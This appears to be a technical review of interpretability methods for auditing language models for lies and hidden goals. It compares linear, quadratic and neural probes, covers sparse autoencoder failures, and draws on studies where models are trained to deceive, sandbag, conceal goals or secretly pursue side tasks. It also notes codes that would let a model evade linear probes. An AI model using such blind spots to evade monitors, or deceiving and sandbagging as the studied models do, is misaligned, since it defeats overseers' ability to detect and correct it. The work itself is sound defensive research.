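The small neural network's results should worry auditors who plan to handle nonlinear encodings by switching to an expressive probe. At size 64, the network recovers almost none of the information, although all of it is present. The onion probe succeeds because the researchers built the peeling into it, which they could do only after guessing the format.

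The onion edit also works in the large networks, which have separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues think the edit can imitate sharply closing gates well enough to succeed there, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion encoding. The evidence for an onion is strong only in the smallest networks, where every linear edit also fails. Small state size alone doesn't explain those failures, because linear tools worked in networks of size 64 that did not receive their own outputs while repeating, and so could not peel. In those networks, a linear probe reached 89% accuracy and the edit for pairs 95%.

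The network seems to use this code because it lacks room for separate directions. By the researchers' count, giving every token in every position its own direction would require 300 directions in a state of 64 numbers, whereas an onion code needs only 30 directions at different scales. They suggest that large language models are under similar pressure, because they fit an enormous number of features into comparatively few activations. However, they did not test any transformers, and an onion code only suits information that the model will need in a fixed order, so it would be a poor way to store a record of lying that the model may need at any moment. The result shows that ordinary training can produce this kind of code, but not how often it does so in language models.

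### Concepts that need several dimensions

Linear probes can read some of what people call nonlinear. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one dimension. A feature counts only if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. If latitude and longitude vary independently, they fail this test because they are two separate features. The days of the week pass, and in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, both the days and the months lie in order around circles. Experiments that changed the activations indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

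A linear probe can read a day from the circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced at distance 1 from the centre and the probe's weights point towards Monday, then Monday scores 1, Sunday and Tuesday score 0.62, and the rest score less, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in the sense of lying in a small flat subspace. They claim only that the subspace has more than one dimension. Lee and colleagues list these circles among their counterexamples, along with spirals that represent numbers, but a probe may still be able to find a counterexample of this kind.

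No straight line through the circle separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, so a model that did something forbidden on exactly those days could evade a linear probe that used only the circle. Steering can fail even where probing works, because moving forward a day requires a rotation, which adding a fixed vector cannot produce. For example, adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Wednesday gives a point nearly twice as far from the centre, still roughly in Wednesday's direction, instead of Thursday.

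### Directions that drown each other out

A concept can have a direction of its own and still be hard to read, because other concepts interfere. In the notation of Garg and colleagues, concept j has strength zⱼ and adds zⱼaⱼ to the activations, where aⱼ is its direction. A linear probe for concept i with weights bᵢ then gives the score

zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum over all other concepts j of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ).

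The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. Suppose the signal is 1 when the chatbot lies, and 50 other concepts are present, each with an overlap bᵢ·aⱼ of magnitude 0.02. If the overlaps are all positive, the interference adds up to 1, and an honest answer looks like a lie. Keeping each overlap below a limit proportional to 1/k rules this out for every combination of k concepts. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow with k², as in the earlier bounds for linear decoding.

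But the signs will usually be mixed. Fifty overlaps of 0.02 with random signs typically add up to about 0.14, which is harmless. Vompa shows that if the directions are random and the auditor accepts a small chance of failure on any given set of concepts, d only has to grow in proportion to k times the logarithm of m, the number of concepts. With a million concepts, 50 of them present, a tolerated error of 0.5, a 1% chance of failure and no other noise, about 7,600 activations are enough under Vompa's formula. The construction by Garg and colleagues, which covers every combination at once, uses about 645,000. Proofs guarantee success at these sizes, but a probe may well succeed with fewer activations.

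For most concepts on ordinary text, I find the typical case more informative than the worst one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise stresses that the obstacle is many concepts being present at once, not a general shortage of readable directions. However, an audit often looks for something rare in an unusual text, such as a lie told in a situation unlike any in training. Vompa notes that concepts which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions that make each other easier to read, and that this help is missing for "Christmas in July". It is probably missing for such a lie too.

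Small changes to the probe don't remove the interference. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound when the probe only has to put each text on the correct side of a threshold, and applying an increasing function to its score doesn't help. Good probes for two concepts also don't guarantee a good probe for their combination. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes concepts that a probe reads with small error from concepts that it only separates with a threshold. If the scores for "the answer is false" and "the model knows better" are each close to 0 or 1, their sum exceeds 1.5 only when both hold. But if the scores are only known to be above or below some threshold, one very large score can push the sum past the cutoff by itself, and there may be no weighted sum that detects the combination.

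Interference also makes the direction for reading a concept differ from the direction for steering it. Suppose that lying adds (1, 0) to the activations and apologising adds (1, 1). A lie probe that ignores apologies needs the weights (1, −1). An auditor who steers with those weights adds two units of lying and removes one unit of apologising, since (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1). Garg and colleagues show that the direction that reads a concept can be almost at right angles to the one that stores it, but only if at least one of the two vectors is long. A probe may therefore read a concept correctly even when steering with its weights has a strange effect or none.

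When interference between concepts is what limits a linear probe, a better decoder can still separate them, because the activations remain a sum of the concepts' contributions. One such decoder, matching pursuit, finds the direction that best fits the activations, subtracts its contribution and repeats. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder computes only one weighted sum per direction, so Vompa argues that it has the same limit as a linear probe. Transformers have enough layers to perform repeated subtraction, so they could use features that a standard sparse autoencoder cannot detect.

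## What sparse dictionaries do with nonlinear codes

A sparse autoencoder puts a threshold on every weighted sum it computes, so it can pick up some codes that a linear probe misses. Each entry j in its dictionary has encoder weights wⱼ, a constant cⱼ and a direction dⱼ of length 1. For an activation vector x, the entry's strength and the reconstruction x̂ are

fⱼ = max(0, wⱼ·x + cⱼ)

x̂ = b + the sum over all entries of fⱼdⱼ,

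where b is a constant vector. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × the sum of all strengths.

The residue x − x̂ is the part of the activations that the reconstruction leaves out. λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes two newer thresholds. JumpReLU leaves a sum unchanged if it exceeds a learned cutoff and sets it to zero otherwise. TopK keeps the k largest sums and discards the rest.

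In the earlier code, an activation x is −0.2 or 0.2 for lies and −2 or 2 for honest answers. If the layer contains nothing else, the only possible directions are up and down, so two dictionary entries are enough. Each unit of strength adds λ to the loss and reduces the squared error at a rate of twice the remaining error, so training stops increasing the strength when the remaining error is λ/2. The best encoder is therefore max(0, x − λ/2) for the upward entry and max(0, −x − λ/2) for the downward one.

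If λ is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.25. Every honest answer activates one of the two entries with strength 1.75. No lie activates either entry, so the dictionary has no entry for lying, and each lie's whole activation is left in the residue. The dictionary still explains 97.5% of the variance because the activations for lies are small.

If λ is 0.1, the cutoff falls to 0.05 and lies exceed it. The upward entry has strength 0.15 for half of the lies and 1.95 for half of the honest answers, and the downward entry has the same strengths for the other halves. Researchers often name an entry after the texts that activate it most strongly, and here those would all be honest answers.

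The dictionary keeps the information in both cases. With λ at 0.1, the two strengths add up to 0.15 for lies and 1.95 for honest answers, and with λ at 0.5 they add up to 0 and 1.75. A linear probe on the strengths would separate the classes perfectly, which is one reason to train lie probes on a dictionary. But the auditor needs labelled lies to train the probe. Someone who only reads through the list of entries, as the inventory claim requires, would find nothing about lying.

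### What the threshold can separate

An entry with a simple threshold, as in a ReLU autoencoder, is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Projecting Assumptions* that ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders implicitly assume that a flat boundary separates each concept from the others. A concept that breaks this assumption may still get several entries, each covering part of it.

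The exclusive-or of answer and belief, which defeats a linear probe, is an example. Lies sit at two opposite corners of a square, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and a flat boundary can separate either one from the other corners. An entry pointing towards (1, −1) would fire only when the chatbot says "yes" and believes "no", and a second entry could cover the opposite lie. Training favours these entries because building (1, −1) from separate directions for answer and belief takes a total strength of about 2, while a single diagonal direction takes about 1.4 and so incurs a smaller penalty. An auditor who read the list of entries would find both kinds of lie.

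The threshold doesn't help if lies cluster at a point and honest answers surround them evenly. Any flat boundary that puts the cluster on its active side also puts at least half of the honest answers there, so no dictionary entry can fire only for lies.

TopK is more flexible because it selects the k entries with the largest weighted sums, so the region where an entry is selected can have several flat sides. Hindupur and colleagues expect it to handle concepts that lie at different angles. It does worse with concepts that differ in length. If the encoder's constants are zero, doubling an activation vector doubles every weighted sum, so the same k entries are selected. TopK also uses the same number of entries for every input, although some concepts need more dimensions than others.

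Hindupur and colleagues built an autoencoder, SpaDE, that allows curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions. They report that it found concepts that standard architectures missed, both in toy models and in real activations. They also argue that no architecture is best for every code, so an auditor who doesn't know how a model stores its goals can't know which one to use.

### Concepts scattered across many entries

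A dictionary can reconstruct circles and other curved shapes well and still make them hard to recognise. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two clean ways to represent such a shape. A small, fixed group of entries can span all of it, or many entries can each cover one patch. In trained dictionaries, they found a mixture of the two, with redundant entries that respond either to one patch or to much of the shape. They argue that examining such entries one by one may reveal no meaning or suggest a false one.

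In their synthetic tests, with 128 activations and 512 entries, the clean group solution was most common when about four entries were active at a time and became rarer with more or fewer. Even when the entries were scattered, the researchers could reassemble the shapes by looking for entries that tended to fire together or tended not to. An auditor can do the same without labels, but entries that respond to several things make the method unreliable.

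Patches may also take up entries that could otherwise represent rarer concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points around a circle. Two dimensions are enough to describe the circle, yet the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of entries. Training may therefore use a new entry to fit a common circle slightly better instead of to represent a rare concept. In one simulation with a single common shape of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million entries captured only 3 million features.

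Real dictionaries might not waste entries on patches. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the autoencoders soon stopped benefiting from extra entries. Michaud and colleagues think real features may vary in this way, but they leave open whether the waste occurs in practice.

### Missing features that are perfectly linear

Dictionaries miss a great deal even when every feature is a direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional activation space and made artificial data by adding about 20 at a time. They gave each dictionary 3,200 entries and set it to use 20 at a time, to match how the data was made.

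When all features were equally common, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them. The other three architectures (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Rarely active goals would therefore be easy to miss even if the model stored them linearly.

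Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones instead. One baseline has random directions that training can't change, and another has random encoder weights. In a third, training can move each direction only a limited distance from its random start. The results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, are:

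| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of a probe on one entry | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

When a language model judged how easy the entries were to describe, the first baseline below the trained dictionary also came close to it, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests don't show that a dictionary has found the model's features.

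That seems right, but the baselines look stronger in the paper's headline than in its table, because the headline takes the best baseline for each score. No single baseline matches the trained dictionary on every score. The directions kept near a random start are also less random than they sound. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start, but it can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, which is a lot of alignment with a real feature in a space of 2,304 activations.

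Some of the tests used to evaluate sparse dictionaries are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard test suite. Two of them measure what happens to a concept when researchers delete the entries most associated with it. With 500 entries deleted, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes dictionaries worse. For a probe on one entry, two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A newer version of that test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, needs a difference of only 0.004. Chanin found it the most reliable of the six, though it still distinguished variants of one architecture poorly. He checked several scores against synthetic data in which every feature is a direction, so even the best score is untested on nonlinear codes.

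A dictionary entry can also closely match a feature's direction without firing when the feature is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy model to represent 32 features with 8 activations, and the model kept 22 of them. Bal then trained dictionaries on the model's activations, found the entry closest to each feature, and tested whether that entry had any effect when the feature was present. In a poorly trained dictionary, all 22 features had a close match, but for 17 of them the matching entry never fired. In a well-trained dictionary, this happened for 2 of the 22.

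Part of the explanation is that two rare features can share an axis by pointing in opposite directions. The usual comparison ignores signs, so an entry for one feature also counts as a match for its opposite. But an entry's strength can't be negative, so it stays at zero when the opposite feature is present. An auditor can still steer the opposite feature by subtracting the entry's direction, but can't detect it from the entry's strength.

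In Bal's experiments, a dictionary could have lower reconstruction error yet recover fewer features. Allowing 13 active entries instead of 4 cut the error by a factor of about 34, while the share of features with a close match fell from 100% to 11%. Bal also checked a published dictionary for GPT-2 small against 83 concepts. Seven had a close match, and one of those matches was inactive. The study has a single author and uses mostly toy data, so its percentages are weak evidence about large models. Still, before relying on an entry, an auditor can confirm with little effort that it fires when the concept is present.

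### What is in the residue

Researchers call the part of the activations that dictionaries fail to explain "dark matter". If a model stored a goal in a form that no dictionary entry picks up, an auditor would expect to find it there. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map to predict this residue from the original activations in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The map typically explained about half of the residue, with a range from 15% to 72%.

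The predictable half looks like an ordinary training failure. It suggests that the dictionary mostly fails to learn whole groups of directions, which a linear probe on the activations could still read. The unpredictable half is harder to explain. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active entries was fixed. When the researchers trained new dictionaries on each half, the one for the unpredictable half left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable half, and its entries were somewhat harder to interpret. Choosing the active entries with a slower, more careful search barely reduced the unpredictable half. Both halves hurt the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

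Engels and colleagues call the unpredictable half "nonlinear error", meaning that no linear map predicts it from the activations. Even a concept stored along a single direction can cause this error. Suppose a concept is sometimes present at 0.2 and sometimes at 2, and the cutoff is 0.25. The dictionary misses the weak cases entirely but loses only a little of the strong ones, so the error is a nonlinear function of the activation even though the concept is linear. The persistence of this half is therefore consistent with both nonlinear storage and imperfect encoders.

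The same ambiguity affects nearly all the evidence from real models. A concept could be missing from a dictionary because it is encoded nonlinearly, or because it is too rare, too weak, or crowded out by more common concepts. Korznikov et al. and Bal found failures in synthetic data where every feature is a direction, so those failures come from training and measurement. Hindupur et al. deliberately varied the shape of the code in toy experiments, and their results are evidence that the shape also contributes to failures. Nobody has yet determined how many of the failures on a real language model come from the shape of the code and how many come from training and measurement.

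In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) makes the boldest claim about the residue, which is that it contains a second code recording how concepts combine. Claflin trained a dictionary of 50,000 entries on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then predicted the residue from the strengths of the entries, using weighted sums and products of pairs. This reduced the error on new text by 23.4%, but only 4.5% of the correction came from the products.

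Training everything together did better, reducing the distortion of the model's predictions by 51.9%. The linear part alone reduced it by 50.9%. Claflin also changed one of the supposed combination features and found that the effect on the model's word choices depended on both formality and emotion (p = 0.027). This is weak support because the feature was the most sensitive of 7,500.

Even if the result holds up, it wouldn't show that the residue contains new information, because anything that can be predicted from the strengths is already in them. A goal that no entry records would more likely be in the part of the residue that Claflin's method failed to predict. The claim is worth testing on other models and layers, and against a larger dictionary, which Claflin accepts might learn much of the linear part by itself.

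### What an auditor should report

An auditor who relies on a dictionary should first report how much variance it leaves unexplained, both overall and for the texts that matter to the audit. In the example with λ at 0.5, the dictionary explains 97.5% of the variance overall but none of the variance among lies, and an average over ordinary text would not show this failure.

The auditor should also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activations and report what changes. Researchers usually measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text on average, but a rare behaviour could disappear without noticeably changing that average. For a lie detector, the auditor would check whether the model still lies in the same situations. If it stops, the residue may contain something that lying depends on, or the reconstruction may have damaged the model more generally. The auditor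 can test for general damage by adding random noise of the same size as the residue to the original activations and checking whether the model still lies.

The dictionary may have no entry for lying even if the model keeps lying. In the example, the dictionary reconstructs every lie as 0, and a model that treats values near zero as lies would behave exactly as before.

Finally, the auditor should train linear and expressive probes on the residue, using labelled lies, and compare them with the same probes on the original activations. If a probe can separate lies from honest answers using only the residue, the entries leave out something related to lying, and the auditor can't treat the list as complete. A failed probe is less informative, because the dictionary may have removed most of the difference. In the example, the squared values for lies and honest answers are 0.04 and 4 in the original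 activations but 0.04 and 0.0625 in the residue, where a little noise would hide the difference.

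## Comparing linear and nonlinear probes for truth, lying and hidden goals

The Othello experiments show that a gap between linear and nonlinear probes can be misleading. *Emergent World Representations* used linear probes and small neural networks to read the state of each board square from the same activations. At the best layer for each, the linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong and the nonlinear probes only 1.7%. Both had error rates of about 26% on a copy of the Othello model with random weights, so the nonlinear probes were probably not working out the board by themselves. The gap therefore looked like strong evidence for a nonlinear encoding.

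Then Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine" and "yours", and the error of the linear probes fell to 0.4% at the best layer, lower than the neural networks had managed with the old labels. (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives the looser figure of less than 10%, which fits the 9% error at the earliest layer.)

Anyone using linear probes for "black" and "white" would have misread a fifth of the board, so the gap was real. But it came from the choice of labels, and an auditor can seldom rule out that explanation. The neural network probes could decode the board despite the wrong labels, which is a good reason to try expressive probes even if the linear representation hypothesis is true.

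### Running the comparison

To learn why one probe does better than another, the auditor should change one thing at a time:

1. Save the activations once, at fixed layers and tokens, and use them for every probe.
2. Split the examples by source question or scenario, so that near-copies of a training example don't end up in the test set.
3. At one layer and one token, train a mass-mean probe, a logistic probe, a quadratic probe and a small neural network.
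4. Give the probes more tokens and layers. Start with a linear probe on the combined activations, then train an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and layer.
5. Test each probe on held-out examples of the kind of lie it learned from, and on every other kind.
6. Report the AUROC, and also the share of lies caught at a threshold fixed in advance on honest answers.

The mass-mean and logistic probes are both linear, so a performance gap between them doesn't show whether the boundary is curved. It usually means that other concepts interfere and the logistic probe has learned to compensate.

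A full quadratic probe has a weight for every pair of activations, which comes to 25 million weights for a layer with 5,000 activations. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use a cheaper version. For activations z, the score is

w₀ + w·z + the sum over r of λᵣ(uᵣ·z)²,

where each uᵣ is a learned direction and λᵣ is its weight. With 64 directions, the squared part needs only about 320,000 weights. In the earlier example, where an activation x is ±0.2 for lies and ±2 for honest answers, one direction along x with a negative λ would be enough.

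Oldfield and colleagues fit the probe's linear part first, freeze it, and then train the squared terms, followed by higher powers up to the fifth. This suits an audit well because the quadratic probe contains the linear one unchanged, so any difference between their scores must come from the squared terms.

### What a gap means, and what a tie means

The results within one dataset and across datasets have to be read together:

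| Linear probe, same dataset | Expressive probe, same dataset | Linear probe, new dataset | Explanation to test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | The information is linear in both datasets |
| Good | Good | Poor | The training examples were too narrow |
| Poor | Good | Poor | Nonlinear encoding, or the wrong labels |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | No information here, or a format that neither probe reads |

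A gap between the probes within one dataset may also arise because the auditor tuned the linear probe badly, or because the expressive probe learned the task itself. A control task can help detect the second problem.

Equal scores from a linear and a nonlinear probe are informative only if both scores are high. If both are low, the auditor may have chosen the wrong layer or token, the labels may be noisy, or the information may be present in a format that neither probe can decode, as happened with the onion code in the smallest networks that Csordás and colleagues trained.

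If a linear probe fails on a new dataset, the most useful next step is to label some examples from that dataset and refit the probe on them. If the refitted probe works, the information was linearly encoded there and the old probe was using the wrong direction. If the refitted probe fails and an expressive probe succeeds on the same examples, nonlinear encoding becomes a serious possibility.

### Probes that fail on new kinds of lies

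Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that classifiers trained on a model's activations can predict whether a statement is true, and Marks and Tegmark found in *The Geometry of Truth* that much of this information lies along directions in activation space. But a direction that works for one set of statements may fail for another. As *Beyond Liars' Bench* recounts, Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that linear probes often fail when moved from affirmative statements to negated ones. They got better results by projecting the activations onto a plane, with one direction for truth and one for whether the statement is negated.

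A linear probe can do much worse than guessing on new data even when the encoding is linear. Suppose lying adds (1, 2) to two activations in conversations and (1, −2) in coding tasks, and honest answers give (0, 0) in both. A mass-mean probe trained on conversations has the weights (1, 2). In coding tasks, it gives every lie a score of 1 − 4 = −3 and every honest answer 0, so its AUROC is 0. If the training data contains equally many lies from both contexts, the weights become (1, 0), and the probe works in both. Training a quadratic probe only on conversations would not favor this solution, because the data contains no lies from coding tasks.

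*Beyond Liars' Bench* tests this kind of transfer on a larger scale. The probes learned from 1,000 examples in DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then had to detect four other kinds of lies told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a mid-sized open model. In one set, the model tries to convince the user that it is, for example, human. In another, it conceals that it knows the user's gender. The other two involve harmful requests, where the model either gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions or denies having dangerous knowledge. The table gives AUROCs two-thirds of the way through the network, along with averages that also include an earlier layer:

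| Probe | Human or AI | User's gender | Wrong answers | Denied knowledge | Average, both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Logistic | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Logistic, after a follow-up question | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| The same, trained on each test set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

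The quadratic probe did worse than the logistic probe on average, which suggests that nonlinear encoding was not the main reason for the misses. The training data mattered far more than the type of probe. The two probes that use a follow-up question both apply logistic regression to the end of a prefilled answer to "Was your last response deceptive?". Training on half of each test set, instead of on DolusChat, raised the average from 0.41 to 0.93. Comparing the 0.93 with the ordinary logistic probe's 0.47 would be less fair, because those two probes also read different tokens.

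The 0.93 is optimistic because a probe could use any accidental difference between lies and honest answers that both halves of a test set share.

The 0.13 for denied knowledge means that the probe separates these lies from honest answers well but in the wrong direction, since reversing its ranking would give 0.87. The paper concludes that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications. Alternatively, the probe may partly respond to alarming content. Honest answers in this set admit to dangerous knowledge and lies deny it, so such a probe would rank them backwards. In either case, an auditor without labels for the new lies would not know to reverse the score.

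The wrong answers under harmful prompts are the best candidates for a nonlinear encoding, because even a linear probe trained on the test set reached only 0.82, and 0.75 at the earlier layer. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) doesn't include the obvious next test, a quadratic probe trained on the same examples. It also reports noisy labels in this setting, which would limit any probe's performance.

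On Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, the quadratic probe did slightly better than the logistic one when both read the activations directly, with an average AUROC of just over 0.55 against 0.50. Nearly all of the difference comes from denied knowledge, where the logistic probe scored 0.35, which is below chance, and the quadratic one 0.54. Because 0.54 is still close to chance, the improvement is hardly evidence that the model stores lies in squares and products of activations. A logistic probe on the feature strengths of a sparse dictionary did no better than one on the activations, although the dictionary's thresholds let such a probe detect some nonlinear codes. The paper has no significance tests, so small differences in either model could be noise.

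### A hundred directions for deception

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that linear probes could detect deception along many different directions. They asked models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions and trained a logistic probe to tell the arguments apart. They then removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 for two larger models. The best probes were initially more than 90% accurate.

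Every probe in the experiment was linear, and the number of directions that had to be removed depends on the method. The result therefore doesn't show that deception is too complicated for linear probes, although Hollinsworth and colleagues cite it as a reason to use more expressive ones. The rule that Belrose and colleagues proved implies that removing a single direction, the difference between the average deceptive and average honest activation, would leave no signal for logistic regression to find in the examples used to compute those averages. A logistic probe usually points in a somewhat different direction because it compensates for other concepts, so removing its direction leaves part of the difference for the next probe to find.

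The result shows that many weighted sums can separate lies from honest answers in the same training set. Some of them may respond mostly to things that happened to accompany lying in that set, such as a strained style of argument. Training picks one of these sums, and the training data can't show which will work on a new kind of lie. This could explain a lot of poor transfer even if lying is not encoded nonlinearly.

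### Curved boundaries, more text and more data

Expressive probes do better than linear ones in some tests. Oldfield and colleagues trained theirs on about 69,000 prompts to detect harmful requests, which are easier to label than lying. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. On a 100-point scale, polynomials up to the fifth power scored 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than a linear probe across four models.

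The gain was larger on ToxicChat, a dataset with different prompts and a different standard of harm. F1 rose from 46.3 to 57.7 for a Gemma 3 model, and false alarms on harmless prompts fell from 12.5% to 8.0%. So extra flexibility doesn't necessarily make a probe worse on new data. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small training sets, where they expect overfitting to need more attention. The quadratic probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* was trained on only 1,000 examples, which may partly explain why it did so badly.

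Hollinsworth and colleagues built a much larger dataset for lies, called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). It has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half the transcripts contain a lie. Most add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. For instance, an assistant may lie or tell the truth, then answer truthfully or falsely when asked whether it was accurate. All four combinations occur, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that something false came earlier. In nearly all the training examples, the transcript itself contains evidence that the final statement is false, so the same labels can be used for any competent model.

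They trained four kinds of probes on this data, all using the same six layers:

- The linear probe fits logistic regression to the last token at each layer and averages the six results.
- The MLP probe does the same with a small neural network at each layer.
- The covariance probe, adapted from a method developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, reads every token in the last exchange. It uses the average activation and the ways in which activations vary together from token to token.
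- The axial probe is a small transformer that reads the same tokens, looking first across tokens and then across layers.

One of their tests is SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent does a task for a user and sometimes secretly carries out another task as well. The probes have to pick out the steps that follow the start of the secret task. On most of the larger models, the four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. Kimi K3, a very large open model, was the exception:

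| | Linear | MLP | Covariance | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters for Kimi K3, in millions | 0.04 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| AUROC on held-out FIBS examples, Qwen3.5-397B | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| AUROC on SHADE-Arena, Kimi K3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Median AUROC on denials of hidden goals | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

(For the held-out FIBS examples, the linear and MLP figures are averages over single layers, so combining the layers might raise them.)

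Of the rise from 0.89 to 0.98 on Kimi K3, only the step from 0.89 to 0.94 isolates the effect of a curved boundary, because the linear and MLP probes read the same tokens and layers. Even this step may overstate the effect. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tuned the probes, the linear probe's loss was still falling at the highest learning rate they tried, so the linear probe could probably have done better.

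The increase from 0.94 to 0.98 could come from reading more tokens, reading the layers together, or combining all of these nonlinearly. Size doesn't explain it, since the MLP probe has more parameters than either of the probes that beat it. Separating the possible causes would require a linear probe trained on the combined tokens and layers, which the comparison doesn't include.

More training data improved performance on SHADE-Arena for the three largest models, with no sign of levelling off as the training set grew from about 3,000 examples to 153,000. Varied training data may help only when there is enough of it. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, a logistic probe trained on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations did not do best on any test set, perhaps because 1,000 examples were too few to learn what the three have in common.

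Probes with similar AUROCs can still perform very differently once a threshold is fixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. With a follow-up question, all four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. They also set each probe's threshold in advance to flag 5% of honest FIBS examples, using only the score for the answer "Yes." to the follow-up question. On Kimi K3, the covariance and axial probes caught every false answer, while the MLP probe caught 43% and the linear probe 17%. None flagged an honest answer. The linear probe's threshold was too strict for the new data. An auditor could adjust it using some labelled examples from that setting, but without them would miss most of the lies.

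### What a covariance probe can and can't read

Covariance probes seem well suited to codes that leave the class averages equal. Suppose two activations alternate between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from token to token when a chatbot lies, and between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) when it is honest. The activations average (0, 0) over each transcript, so a linear probe on the average can't distinguish lies from honest answers. A covariance probe can, because the product of the two activations is 1 at every token in a lie and −1 at every token in an honest answer.

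But the probe used by Hollinsworth and colleagues measures variation within a transcript, because it subtracts the transcript's average before multiplying activations together. If a lie gives (1, −1) at every token, nothing varies and all the products are zero. The probe's output then depends only on a weighted sum of the average. So, apart from an initial step that divides each activation vector by its length, the probe is no better than a linear one at detecting an exclusive-or code that stays constant throughout the answer. An auditor worried about products of activations should also run a quadratic probe at a single token.

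### Denials of hidden goals

Lies about a hidden goal are harder to detect from a transcript, because the same denial may be honest from one model and false from another. Cooney, Africa and Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to hide something. One assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English and denies it. These models reason in writing before they answer, so the researchers could check that each one recognised what it was denying.

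Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. When they prompted the original models to lie, the median for each of three detectors that don't read the written reasoning was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to hide something, two older detectors fell to 0.50 and 0.52, while the team's own probe, Did-You-Lie, scored 0.65, which is better than guessing. Hollinsworth and colleagues call probes "ineffective" in this study, which is fair for the older detectors but too harsh for Did-You-Lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes but may be useful as one of several tools in an audit.

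Cooney and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with older successes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that linear probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with false alarms on 1% of honest ones, but Cooney's team found a mistake in how the published code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probes caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested their own probes on seven of the 13 models. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. Curved boundaries probably explain little of this improvement, because Cooney and colleagues had already allowed Did-You-Lie to be a small neural network if that worked best on prompted lies. Linear probes trained on FIBS also made up more than half of the difference at their best layer, even though they read only one layer and one token. Their medians at the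 four deeper layers were between 0.74 and 0.86. The two studies also used different questions and different honest answers for comparison, so we can't credit even this part of the improvement entirely to the training data.

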